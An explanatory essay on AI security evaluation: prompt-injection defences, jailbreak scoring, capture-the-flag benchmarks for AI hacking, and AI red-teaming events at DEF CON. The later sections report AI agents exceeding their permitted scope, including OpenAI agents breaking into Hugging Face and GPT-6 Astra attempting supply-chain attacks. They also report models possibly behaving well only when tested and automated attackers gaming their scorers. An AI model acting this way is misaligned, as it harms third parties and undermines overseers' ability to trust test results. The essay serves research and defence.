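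People are not always better than automated scoring at judging whether an attack worked. Rando and his co-authors note that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. But Nasr's team found that automated attackers learned to exploit the scoring and got high marks for attempts that had not succeeded, so the team checked its apparently successful attacks by hand.

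It is also unclear which attacks should count. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful words but the user learns nothing new. A model that refuses every request would pass any jailbreak test but be useless, so researchers also have to measure its helpfulness across an open-ended range of tasks.

Even a clearly successful attack may be impossible to reproduce. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so an attack that worked on Monday may fail on Friday, and outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or blocked one phrase. This weakens the security practitioners' standard as well, since an exploit is conclusive evidence only if other people can repeat it.

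Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks. Kurakin's team asked its attackers to make an agent use a particular tool with particular settings, so a program could check whether they had succeeded. Most of the actions were harmless because the team was testing whether the agent would follow an attacker's instructions, not whether it could recognise danger.

Rando and his co-authors agree that the field is generally making progress on average cases, as newer models are harder to attack. But they think the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Some researchers reply that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image recognition errors, because a model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. However, people can split a harmful request into questions that look innocent on their own.

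### Limiting the damage by design

Many security practitioners would rather not depend on the model's behaviour at all. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1 percent of attacks that still work. Web developers prevent SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form, by keeping commands and data apart. If they relied on a filter that missed 1 percent of attacks, Willison writes, hackers would break into their systems within moments.

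CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to AI agents. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant to send a patient's test results to the address in the patient's latest email. The system would work as follows:

1. One model sees only the nurse's request and writes a short program with the steps to carry out.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It can't use any tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it send or delete anything.
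3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks the hospital's rules. The address came from an email that anyone could have written, so if it isn't one the hospital already trusts, the software asks the nurse for approval.

An attacker may still fool the second model into returning a false address, but the software won't send the results there unless the nurse approves. Bruce Schneier called the design an important advance in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025). The design appeals to security practitioners because they can check the rules and the software that enforces them without predicting what the model will do. Nasr's team left CaMeL and similar designs out of its automated tests because in most of the scenarios the attack could not have worked.

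Simpler designs can follow the same principle. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups for protecting secrets with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it held up, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, that filter's job was unusually well defined, because its makers knew which secrets it had to block.

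These designs make agents less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses patterns, proposed by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, that deliberately stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. The CaMeL paper also states that the system does not fully solve prompt injection, because users have to write and maintain its rules and may tire of approving requests. Anthropic's study suggests that this fatigue is a serious problem. Its testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

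AI safety researchers have a more basic objection, that much of the harm they worry about never crosses a boundary software could guard. A commenter called thom made a similar point about attacks in the Hacker News thread *CaMeL*, arguing that the design can stop an agent from sending a document to a criminal but doesn't help when the output is pure text and the attacker wants to misinform or manipulate the reader. Even without an attacker, if a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, no rule about where data may go would prevent the harm, because it comes from the words themselves.

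Bad judgement is equally hard to contain. When the hospital's assistant wrongly closes the conversation about chest pain, it uses a power it needs for its job. The hospital could take that power away, but then a nurse would have to read every email. Otherwise, the hospital can only train or choose a model with better judgement and measure how often the model goes wrong, so the evidence is again a failure rate.

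Willison could accept this objection, since he was not trying to solve that problem. In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, he warns against confusing moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, with security, which stops an attack from making it leak data or misuse its tools. Guarantees by design suit security, at least where someone can specify in advance what the agent must never do.

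### Safety training as patching

Williams-King and his co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, think safety training is much like patching insecure software. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to refuse harmful requests. When someone finds a new jailbreak, developers train the model against it, but similar attacks may still work. Attackers also have the easier job, since bloggers can maintain lists of working jailbreaks while a good defence takes substantial effort.

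Their closest parallel is memory safety. In older languages such as C, a program can write data beyond the space set aside for it and overwrite something that controls the program. Attackers exploit this to run their own commands. Such errors account for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of work on defences. The only lasting solutions are to use a language that makes the errors impossible or to prove mathematically that the code doesn't contain them.

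A language model has a similar weakness because it receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. But its developers have no safer programming language to switch to. Willison writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model obey one category of text while only processing another. CaMeL works around this by separating the two outside the model.

A good software patch is certain to close a particular hole, whereas a repair to a system that learned from data is less dependable but can also block attacks its developers haven't seen. After Apollo Research attacked an early version of Anthropic's auto mode, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one would have missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old one would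 have caught.

Williams-King and his co-authors want developers to design safety in from the start, ideally with mathematical proofs. A proof holds however intelligent the AI becomes, whereas a model might behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested. High assurance is expensive even for conventional software. Ordinary professional code has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA reduced this to 0.01 for one 400,000-line program, at about $30 million a year, but it has still lost missions to software faults.

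For AI, it is also unclear how to state what should be proved. The theorem people care about most would involve things like human intentions, and Williams-King and his co-authors concede that nobody knows how to express these formally. One alternative that Bengio has worked on is an AI that tracks its uncertainty about what counts as harm and avoids actions it estimates are too risky. That would give developers a limit on the probability of harm, which is weaker than a proof but would not depend on having tested the right attacks.

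## Capture-the-flag contests and their use as tests of AI

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players break into targets that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. Each target contains a secret string, the flag, which players submit to prove they broke in. Security practitioners can treat a captured flag as a working exploit, and machine learning researchers can count it towards a success rate. DEF CON held the first well-known contest in 1996. AI evaluators later adopted the format, although they don't always share the players' view of what counts as a good solution.

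### From login to flag

Suppose the organisers build a website for an imaginary pharmacy and give each player a customer account. The instructions say that the flag is somewhere in the owner's own order. A player might solve the challenge like this:

1. She logs in, places an order and opens the receipt. The page's address ends in "order=1207".
2. She guesses that the site numbers its orders from 1 and that the owner placed the first one as a test.
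3. She changes 1207 to 1. The site checks that she has logged in but not whose order she wants, so it shows her the owner's receipt.
4. The delivery note contains the text "flag{check_who_is_asking}". She pastes it into the scoreboard, which compares it with the stored answer and gives her the points.

Most contests offer a set of separate puzzles like this one, a format called "jeopardy". In the other main format, attack-defence, each team has to keep its own services running while breaking into the other teams' services. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) ranks the contests by difficulty, from picoCTF for school pupils through CSAW for university students to DEF CON for experts.

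Many practitioners learned their trade through these contests. kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by a player whose team regularly placed in the world's top ten, describes them as a ladder on which beginners could see themselves solve more challenges, join better teams and build a reputation that employers noticed. Players also publish write-ups of their solutions for others to learn from. Hack Club FERI's *Rules* allow this only after the contest ends.

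Players particularly enjoy solutions that a challenge's author didn't expect, and kabir.au describes some of these as among the most intriguing. If the pharmacy's builder had carelessly left a backup of the order database where any visitor could download it, a player who found the file would get full points.

### How evaluators adopted the format

Software can check a flag by comparing two strings, so evaluators don't need an expert or another AI model to judge the answer. In Ghanem (2025), *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an evaluator at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that this mattered because the institute often had only a short time with a model before its release. Public contests also supplied a free human baseline, since hundreds of people had already tried the same challenges. But participants' write-ups were online and a model might have seen them in training, so AISI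 also commissioned new challenges.

The early benchmarks were collections of old contest puzzles. InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from picoCTF, and a simple agent built by Palisade Research solved 95 percent of them, according to Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026). Cybench has only 40 tasks, but Ghanem found it useful because it records how long the first human team took to solve each one. NYU CTF has 200 tasks from the university-level CSAW contest.

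Later benchmarks use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, and the agent must trigger each one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which took many of its tasks from *CyberGym*, requires a full exploit. Of its 898 tasks, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 are in the core of the Linux operating system.

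For each task, the agent gets the program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code without permission, which is the only way to read the flag. An attempt counts only if the flag is correct and a second AI agent, after reading the record of the attempt, decides that the exploit used the assigned flaw. When two of these AI judges and human experts examined the same 58 attempts, one judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

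The table shows results for four of the seven models. The first two columns come from runs with the software's standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Counted as successes | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
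| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Scores have risen quickly since that paper came out in May 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on another public benchmark, ExploitBench, up from 78.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as Goryachev (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*. ExploitBench therefore can't show whether the next model is better, but FrontierCyber, from the testing company Irregular, still can. Its challenges set goals on current software and devices without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither solved any in the hardest category.

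### Several attempts, or a place in the rankings

A model's benchmark score depends on how many tries it gets, just as an attacker's chance of beating a defence does. Evaluators write pass@*k* for the chance of solving a task at least once in *k* attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10 percent chance on each has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten. An average score may not show how much extra attempts would help. A model that solves every task half the time and one that always solves the same half of the tasks both average 50 percent, but with ten attempts at each task, the first will solve almost all of them and the second will still solve half.

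ExploitGym allowed one attempt per task. On Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The number solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the average is a better guide if the first failure would alert the defenders.

A team's place in a live contest is a different kind of measure, because it depends on who else is playing and how fast they are. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three contests. At ASIS, one of the year's hardest, it came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, ahead of 93 percent of them. Counting all 715 registered teams would raise that to 97 percent. Yet GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across the three contests. It was in the top three for a third of the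 ASIS contest, so its final place partly reflects how quickly it solved the challenges it could do.

New challenges at least rule out memorised answers. GPT-5 solved one in which a message was encrypted in three layers, each with its own five-character key. Guessing all three keys together would have taken about 2^78 operations, or about seven million years. GPT-5 worked out how to attack the layers separately, which reduced the work to about 2^28 operations, and found the flag after 24 minutes. The researchers pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or gave them to OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT's answer failed, they showed it the error message.

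### AI systems against people

Other AI systems have done well in contests, though their results vary with the opposition. An agent called CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges in the 2025 "AI vs Humans" contest, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from NeuroGrid, a contest between human-only teams and teams that used AI, run by the contest and training company Hack The Box. Tang and colleagues ran four autonomous agents on the 17 new challenges of a campus contest. The first AI entrant in the finals of South Korea's Codegate placed 18th, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026).

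| Contest | AI entrant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans, 2025 | CAI | Sixth overall after three hours, when its makers paused it |
| ASIS qualifier, 2025 | GPT-5 | 25th of 368 teams |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | Teams using AI | The best solved 32 of 36 challenges; one human-only team solved all 36 |
| Campus contest, reported February 2026 | Best autonomous agent | 4,900 of 7,700 points, second place |
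| Codegate finals, July 2026 | An "AI hacker" | 18th in the general division |

The agent's second place on campus is less impressive than it looks beside the other results, because 17 of the 41 players in the study had never entered a CTF before. But the agent's run cost only $96.32, and students who used an AI assistant often got less out of the AI than the agents did working alone. Tang and colleagues found that the students' vague prompts limited the assistant more than its reasoning did.

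At NeuroGrid, AI helped most with speed. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster than the best human-only teams. Across the whole field, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5 percent the ratio fell to 1.69.

### What players say AI has done to the contests

Many players think AI has ruined open online contests. kabir.au complains that they have become "pay-to-win", because a team that can afford more AI agents gets through the challenges faster. It adds that beginners have to use AI to stay on the scoreboard before they have learned the skills it replaces. The post accepts that AI can be useful in security work, but notes that chess players train with computers and still can't consult them during a match. sylvie.fyi (2026), a blog by the person in charge of challenges at the RITSEC contest, reports that nearly all the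 writer's friends thought nobody could do well in one 2026 qualifier without using AI for some of the solving.

Hack The Box reported that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 contest for companies had registered an AI agent. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before, although the organisers had also changed the challenges. The registered agents earned only 4.6 percent of the points, but that figure excludes points won by players who pasted a puzzle into a chatbot and submitted the answer themselves.

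Organisers have tried different solutions. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans language models but says "We won't" about enforcing the ban, relying on players' honesty as it does with other rules. UMassCTF (2026) added an "Old Fashioned" division with the same challenges for people who prefer to play without AI. The security company OtterSec set up a $100,000 fund for new formats. Its *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* argues that AI lifts weak players almost to the level of average ones, so average players no longer see their practice rewarded. AI Village's *HalCTF*, held at DEF CON in 2026, instead had autonomous agents play.

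This is also a problem for AI evaluators. When Ghanem praised the free human baseline, most of the people in it had presumably solved the puzzles themselves. A model that places 25th in an open contest today may be competing mainly with people using other models.

### Unintended solutions and specification gaming

An unforeseen solution that delights CTF players can worry AI safety researchers, who may see specification gaming when a model passes a test in a way the test's designers did not intend. Which judgement fits depends on what the rules allowed, who gave permission and who else was affected.

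CTF players value surprises, but contest rules strictly limit what they may attack. EverSec's *Competition Rules* (2026) restrict players to the systems provided for the contest and forbid them to disrupt services. OWASP's *The Fine Print*, for a contest at DEF CON, names six programs that players may attack and puts the scoring system, the leaderboard and other contestants' work off limits. Players can be as inventive as they like within those limits. A player who downloads the pharmacy's forgotten backup has attacked a permitted target and deserves the points, but one who breaks into the scoreboard to read the flag has cheated.

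The same reasoning applies to a model told only to get the flag from the pharmacy's website. Downloading the backup would be a legitimate solution because it follows the instructions. It might still spoil the measurement if the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could find the fault in the order page.

ExploitGym had this problem on a large scale. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 by exploiting flaws other than the assigned one. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and looked for others. Wang and colleagues did not count these flags as successes but called them an important sign of capability.

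Both decisions make sense. A software company needs the lower number to judge how urgently to fix one flaw, while anyone worried about break-ins needs the higher one, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. These flags would be evidence of specification gaming only if the agent understood that it had to use the assigned flaw and ignored that requirement.

It is harder to judge a model that breaks an unstated rule. Human players receive written rules and already know that hacking without permission is a crime. An evaluator may give a model little more than a goal and a description of its environment. If the model then attacks the scoreboard, it may have failed to infer that the scoreboard was off limits, or it may have inferred this and attacked anyway. Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by adding the scope rules to the instructions and rerunning the test. A model that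 still attacked the scoreboard would be breaking an explicit rule, which both communities would condemn.

Organisers can give permission to attack only their own computers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an ExploitGym run in July 2026, no contest rule could have made that a fair solution. The risk remains with newer models. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers found GPT-6 Astra going beyond its permitted scope.

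AI safety researchers have some reason to worry even about harmless, permitted surprises. If developers reward a model for every flag, however it gets them, it may learn to disregard what people meant and carry that habit into ordinary work, where nobody writes scope rules. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues make this plausible, since later snapshots more often favoured what the grader would reward. Human players mostly keep contest habits out of their jobs, but a model's behaviour in a CTF can't show whether it will do the same. Players also tend to explain their tricks in write-ups, which lets the challenge's author fix it. A score alone doesn't show how a model got the flag, so evaluators have to read the record of what it did.

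### Do the scores measure danger?

CTFs leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Ghanem, who built tests from them, lists many of the faults that a practitioner would. The targets are usually a few Linux machines on one simple network, where every machine can reach every other. They contain few false leads and require little of the tedious exploration that a company's network would. Success means finding a string rather than extracting data or causing a physical effect. Contests very rarely include realistic monitoring by defenders.

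Players also know that every puzzle has a solution, so they have reason to keep going. Some of the flaws in ExploitGym, however, may be impossible to exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that they were facing such a flaw.

AISI responded by building cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with several operating systems and internal barriers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack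 a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

That result largely answers the objections about tidy targets and guaranteed solutions. Irregular's tests on real products are further evidence, since GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser's code engine and a mobile device. OpenAI also uses real-world attack capability rather than puzzle scores to define its most serious warning level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can attack many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

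The scores still reflect favourable conditions. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits when Wang and colleagues used ordinary prompts and left OpenAI's filters on. But the tests may understate the danger in other ways. Mythos Preview was still solving new ExploitGym tasks well after the two-hour limit, and a real attacker could give it more time, better tools and more attempts.

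The objection about defenders is the hardest to answer. Nobody was watching the Zero Energy network, whereas a security team at a real company would have had at least five hours to notice the intruder. Many small organisations have no such team, so the result is more alarming for them than for a bank. Ghanem said the ability to avoid getting caught was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on Irregular's separate set of evasion tests, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

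## Red teaming and the events held jointly

In cybersecurity, red teaming means that a small team imitates a particular kind of attacker against a whole organisation, with an agreed goal and agreed limits. Unlike most capture-the-flag contests, it includes people defending the network. In AI, red teaming usually means that people or programs send prompts to a model to see whether it will produce something its developer doesn't want. Since 2023, hackers, AI companies and AI safety researchers have met at a series of contests and conferences, where the two meanings have caused a good deal of confusion.

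### Two practices with one name

By the 1960s the US military used the term "red team" for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and "blue team" for those who represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" from the military to computer security and then to AI.

Suppose the hospital hires a cyber red team to imitate a ransomware gang, criminals who lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The two sides first write rules of engagement. The goal is to reach the server that holds the backups. The team may send staff fake emails but must not touch equipment that keeps patients alive. The team then looks for any route in, such as an old laptop or a shared password. After a few weeks it reports how far it got, which weaknesses it combined and whether the security staff noticed.

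An AI red team would test the hospital's email assistant and ignore the laptop. The testers might be doctors, paid members of the public or another language model. They would try to get the assistant to give dangerous advice, insult a patient or reveal a record.

| | Cyber red teaming | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An organisation's computers, staff and sometimes buildings | Usually one model, through its prompts |
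| Duration | Usually weeks or longer | From 30–50 minutes per task for crowds to six or seven months for some company programmes |
| Success | Reaching the agreed goal, ideally unnoticed | Getting an unwanted answer, or getting one often |
| Report | The route taken, the weaknesses used and the defenders' response, for the organisation's owner | No standard; anything from a public dataset to a line in a company's report |

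At DEF CON in 2024, researchers from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that in most conversations about AI red teaming, people assumed it meant testing a language model with prompts. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) adds that attendees from cybersecurity still mostly associated "red teaming" with breaking into networks. A company can't substitute one test for the other because they measure different things.

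Some veterans of the field dislike the newer usage. Sven Cattell, a mathematician who founded DEF CON's AI Village, complained in a 2024 talk about a wave of "AI red teamers" who didn't know the history or purpose of the work. According to the abstract in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, some were protecting a company's brand by making it harder for a model to say bad things, and others were testing for bias. Cattell did not consider either to be red teaming.

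### Should AI red teaming join the older practice?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers don't care which parts of a system are AI. A thief who wants a hospital's records will go through its AI assistant if that is easiest, and will use a stolen password if it isn't. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is therefore not imitating a real attacker.

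One review covered 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them covered planning with the client, scanning the network or breaking into ordinary software. Published papers may not reflect what hired teams do, since clients often keep their reports private.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt three habits from security:

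- **Naming the attacker.** A team should say whom it is imitating and what that attacker can do. Much research on jailbreaks ignores the possibility that the attacker could find the same information with a web search.
- **Agreeing on duties.** The company sets the scope and promises not to sue testers who act in good faith, and the testers stay within the limits. Both sides settle beforehand who will tell whom about a flaw.
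- **Sharing tools.** Cyber red teams have well-maintained collections of common attacks, whereas most AI red-teaming tools are research code that nobody maintains.

Cyber red teams would have to change too. A model may fail in ways that nobody can explain, and there may be no patch. Sinha and colleagues point out that security practitioners faced this before with Spectre, a class of flaws in the design of modern processors. The industry blocked known exploits where it could and added other layers of defence. Red teams would also need psychologists to assess harm to a user's mental health, or chemists to judge advice about weapons. They would have to protect their own testers from disturbing material.

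The paper also describes the opposing view, that AI differs so much from ordinary software that each needs its own red teams. Supporters of this view want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws, and separate bounty programmes with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are of the same kind even if the systems are not, and that the security field adapted to the internet and cloud computing without starting over.

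The reply is convincing where there is an attacker. It works less well for the hospital's missed email about chest pain, where there is no attacker for a red team to imitate. It also fits poorly with the paper's account of how AI fails in new ways. If a cyber red team hires psychologists and runs hundreds of ordinary conversations to find such failures, it is doing most of what AI red teams already do, and the main remaining question is which profession's rules apply. Those rules matter because an AI red team that wrote down its scope and the attacker it assumed would produce results that other people could interpret.

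Misalignment is harder to fit into red teaming because the software itself becomes the adversary. Sinha and colleagues compare this with planning for insider threats. They judged in 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues wrote that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk would "verge on security theater", meaning protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Three of these five researchers, Feffer, Sinha and Heidari, later helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which is partly their own proposal for fixing the problem.

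One study examined six red-teaming exercises, run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic (twice) and DEF CON. Each uncovered harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three produced public examples of what the testers had found, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where it was easy to get a bad answer and left harder ones unexplored. An internal team has a conflict of interest and will probably never recommend blocking a release, while an external team can recommend it but has no power to enforce it.

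Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they tested. Of these, 69 tested risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt purely with risks that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private data or help with phishing. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. But even help with phishing is sometimes legitimate, because a cyber red team with permission to test the hospital's staff needs a convincing phishing email.

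Spelda and Stritecky (2025), two scholars of security politics, take this criticism further in *Security practices in AI development*. They argue that alignment training and red teaming cannot guarantee that a model is safe, and that companies use repeated testing and retraining to make their safety claims acceptable to the public. They draw a comparison to ordinary software, where a program with 50 yes-or-no branches can have 2^50 (about 10^15) paths. Checking them all at a million tests a second would take about 36 years, so a tester has to predict the program's behavior from a small sample of paths.

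This comparison limits what anyone can claim from a test, but the same limit applies to ordinary software, and companies still find it worthwhile to hire cyber red teams. Feffer and colleagues found that, in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed. They want testers to state beforehand what they are looking for, who is on the team and what would count as success, and to say afterwards who will fix the problems.

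Cem Anil, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a different defence in 2024. Anil said that models could not yet cause catastrophic harm, so developers should practise finding weaknesses while mistakes would do less damage. The finding that tests never stopped a release is also out of date. Anthropic delayed Mythos in April 2026, though more because of the model's hacking ability than its answers to awkward prompts.

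### DEF CON 2023: a crowd tests eight models

The first large joint event was the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 31 in August 2023. The AI Village ran it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and Scale AI built the platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House backed the event. In the White House post *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury wrote in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* that the aim was to enlarge the community that knows how to evaluate language models.

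About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened. Each participant had 50 minutes at a computer and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law. The platform didn't show which company had made each model. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation to judges for points. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. The three winners each got a graphics card worth $4,500.

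ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* gives the success rates for several challenges:

| Challenge: get the model to... | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Do arithmetic wrongly | 76% |
| Describe a place that doesn't exist | 61% |
| Give false legal information | 45% |
| Treat similar questions about two groups inconsistently | 40% |
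| Say one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

Players submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so these figures are not attack success rates. The 2,702 accepted submissions were about 15 percent of all conversations. The ranking may also partly reflect how easily judges could agree, since anyone can check arithmetic. The judges disagreed over whether one model had failed when its output described doctors as more valuable than people in other professions. Some read this as a statement about a job's value to society, but Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, one of the judges, read it as a ranking of people.

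One well-known way of tricking chatbots failed in all 580 attempts. Players did much better when they asked a question that contained a mistake. For example, a model asked about Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer accepted the claim and praised the country's iron ore. Security practitioners had come to attack the models, but this fault, one of their main findings, can occur without an attacker. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what their users already believe. The organisers' report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints in part, makes a similar point: innocent users may unintentionally lead a model to a wrong answer.

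Some participants didn't find their prior experience useful. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a security researcher who had spent 20 years competing in capture-the-flag contests said he usually found such events easy but struggled with this one. Another participant compared it to a con rather than a hack. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere, called red teaming for language models "super poorly defined". Cattell said the companies had insisted on agreements "more constraining than I'd like". The analysts couldn't say whose model did best because the data didn't identify the companies. Some of the models also had extra filters, while others had almost no safety training.

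The event produced a large collection of conversations for other researchers to use. Its effect on government rules is harder to establish. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the developers of the most advanced models to red-team them and report the results, but the leading companies had promised the White House before the contest that they would do adversarial testing. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

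### DEF CON 2024: flaws instead of tricks

For the next contest, in August 2024, the AI Village borrowed the bug bounty format, in which a company pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab, supplied its model OLMo with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and answers. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The organisers later gave the total earned as $7,850.

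Participants had to find a flaw, which the rules defined as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, so they were testing the model's documentation as much as the model. Suppose the documentation states that the model will refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about minorities. One bad answer doesn't disprove this, because the stated rate allows for five in every hundred. But if a hacker asks 200 such questions and gets 20 bad answers, that is twice the number allowed, and a model that met the stated rate would do that badly by chance only about three times in a thousand.

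Security practitioners who regard one working exploit as proof found this frustrating. Many submitted a single jailbreak, and the judges sent most reports back at the first stage. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 prize for systematic failures. So many people submitted jailbreaks for $50 that the judges stopped paying for them that evening. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks. But the $50 prizes encouraged him to continue, and he learned to collect broader evidence. He won $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work.

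The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher. He recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that he began with a jailbreak, which won him a small bounty. Then an organiser explained the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw. Shea-Blymyer noticed that the documentation did not rule out legal advice, and used 20 prompts to show that OLMo would readily give it, even summarising laws that did not exist. The Allen Institute changed the documentation to warn users against relying on the model for legal advice. This is the clearest change that any of these events produced, though it changed what the developer promised rather than how the model behaved.

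McGregor and colleagues acknowledge the event's weaknesses. They had three months to prepare and had to combine four pieces of software. While judging, they discovered that they had set up WildGuard more permissively than intended, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this, so some reports described a fault in the event's own setup.

The judges also sometimes lacked the expertise to grade submissions. They could consult lawyers about legal advice, but a developer whose model serves doctors or people in other countries would need specialists for each group. The rules eventually required submissions in English because the judges struggled to grade those in Japanese and Korean.

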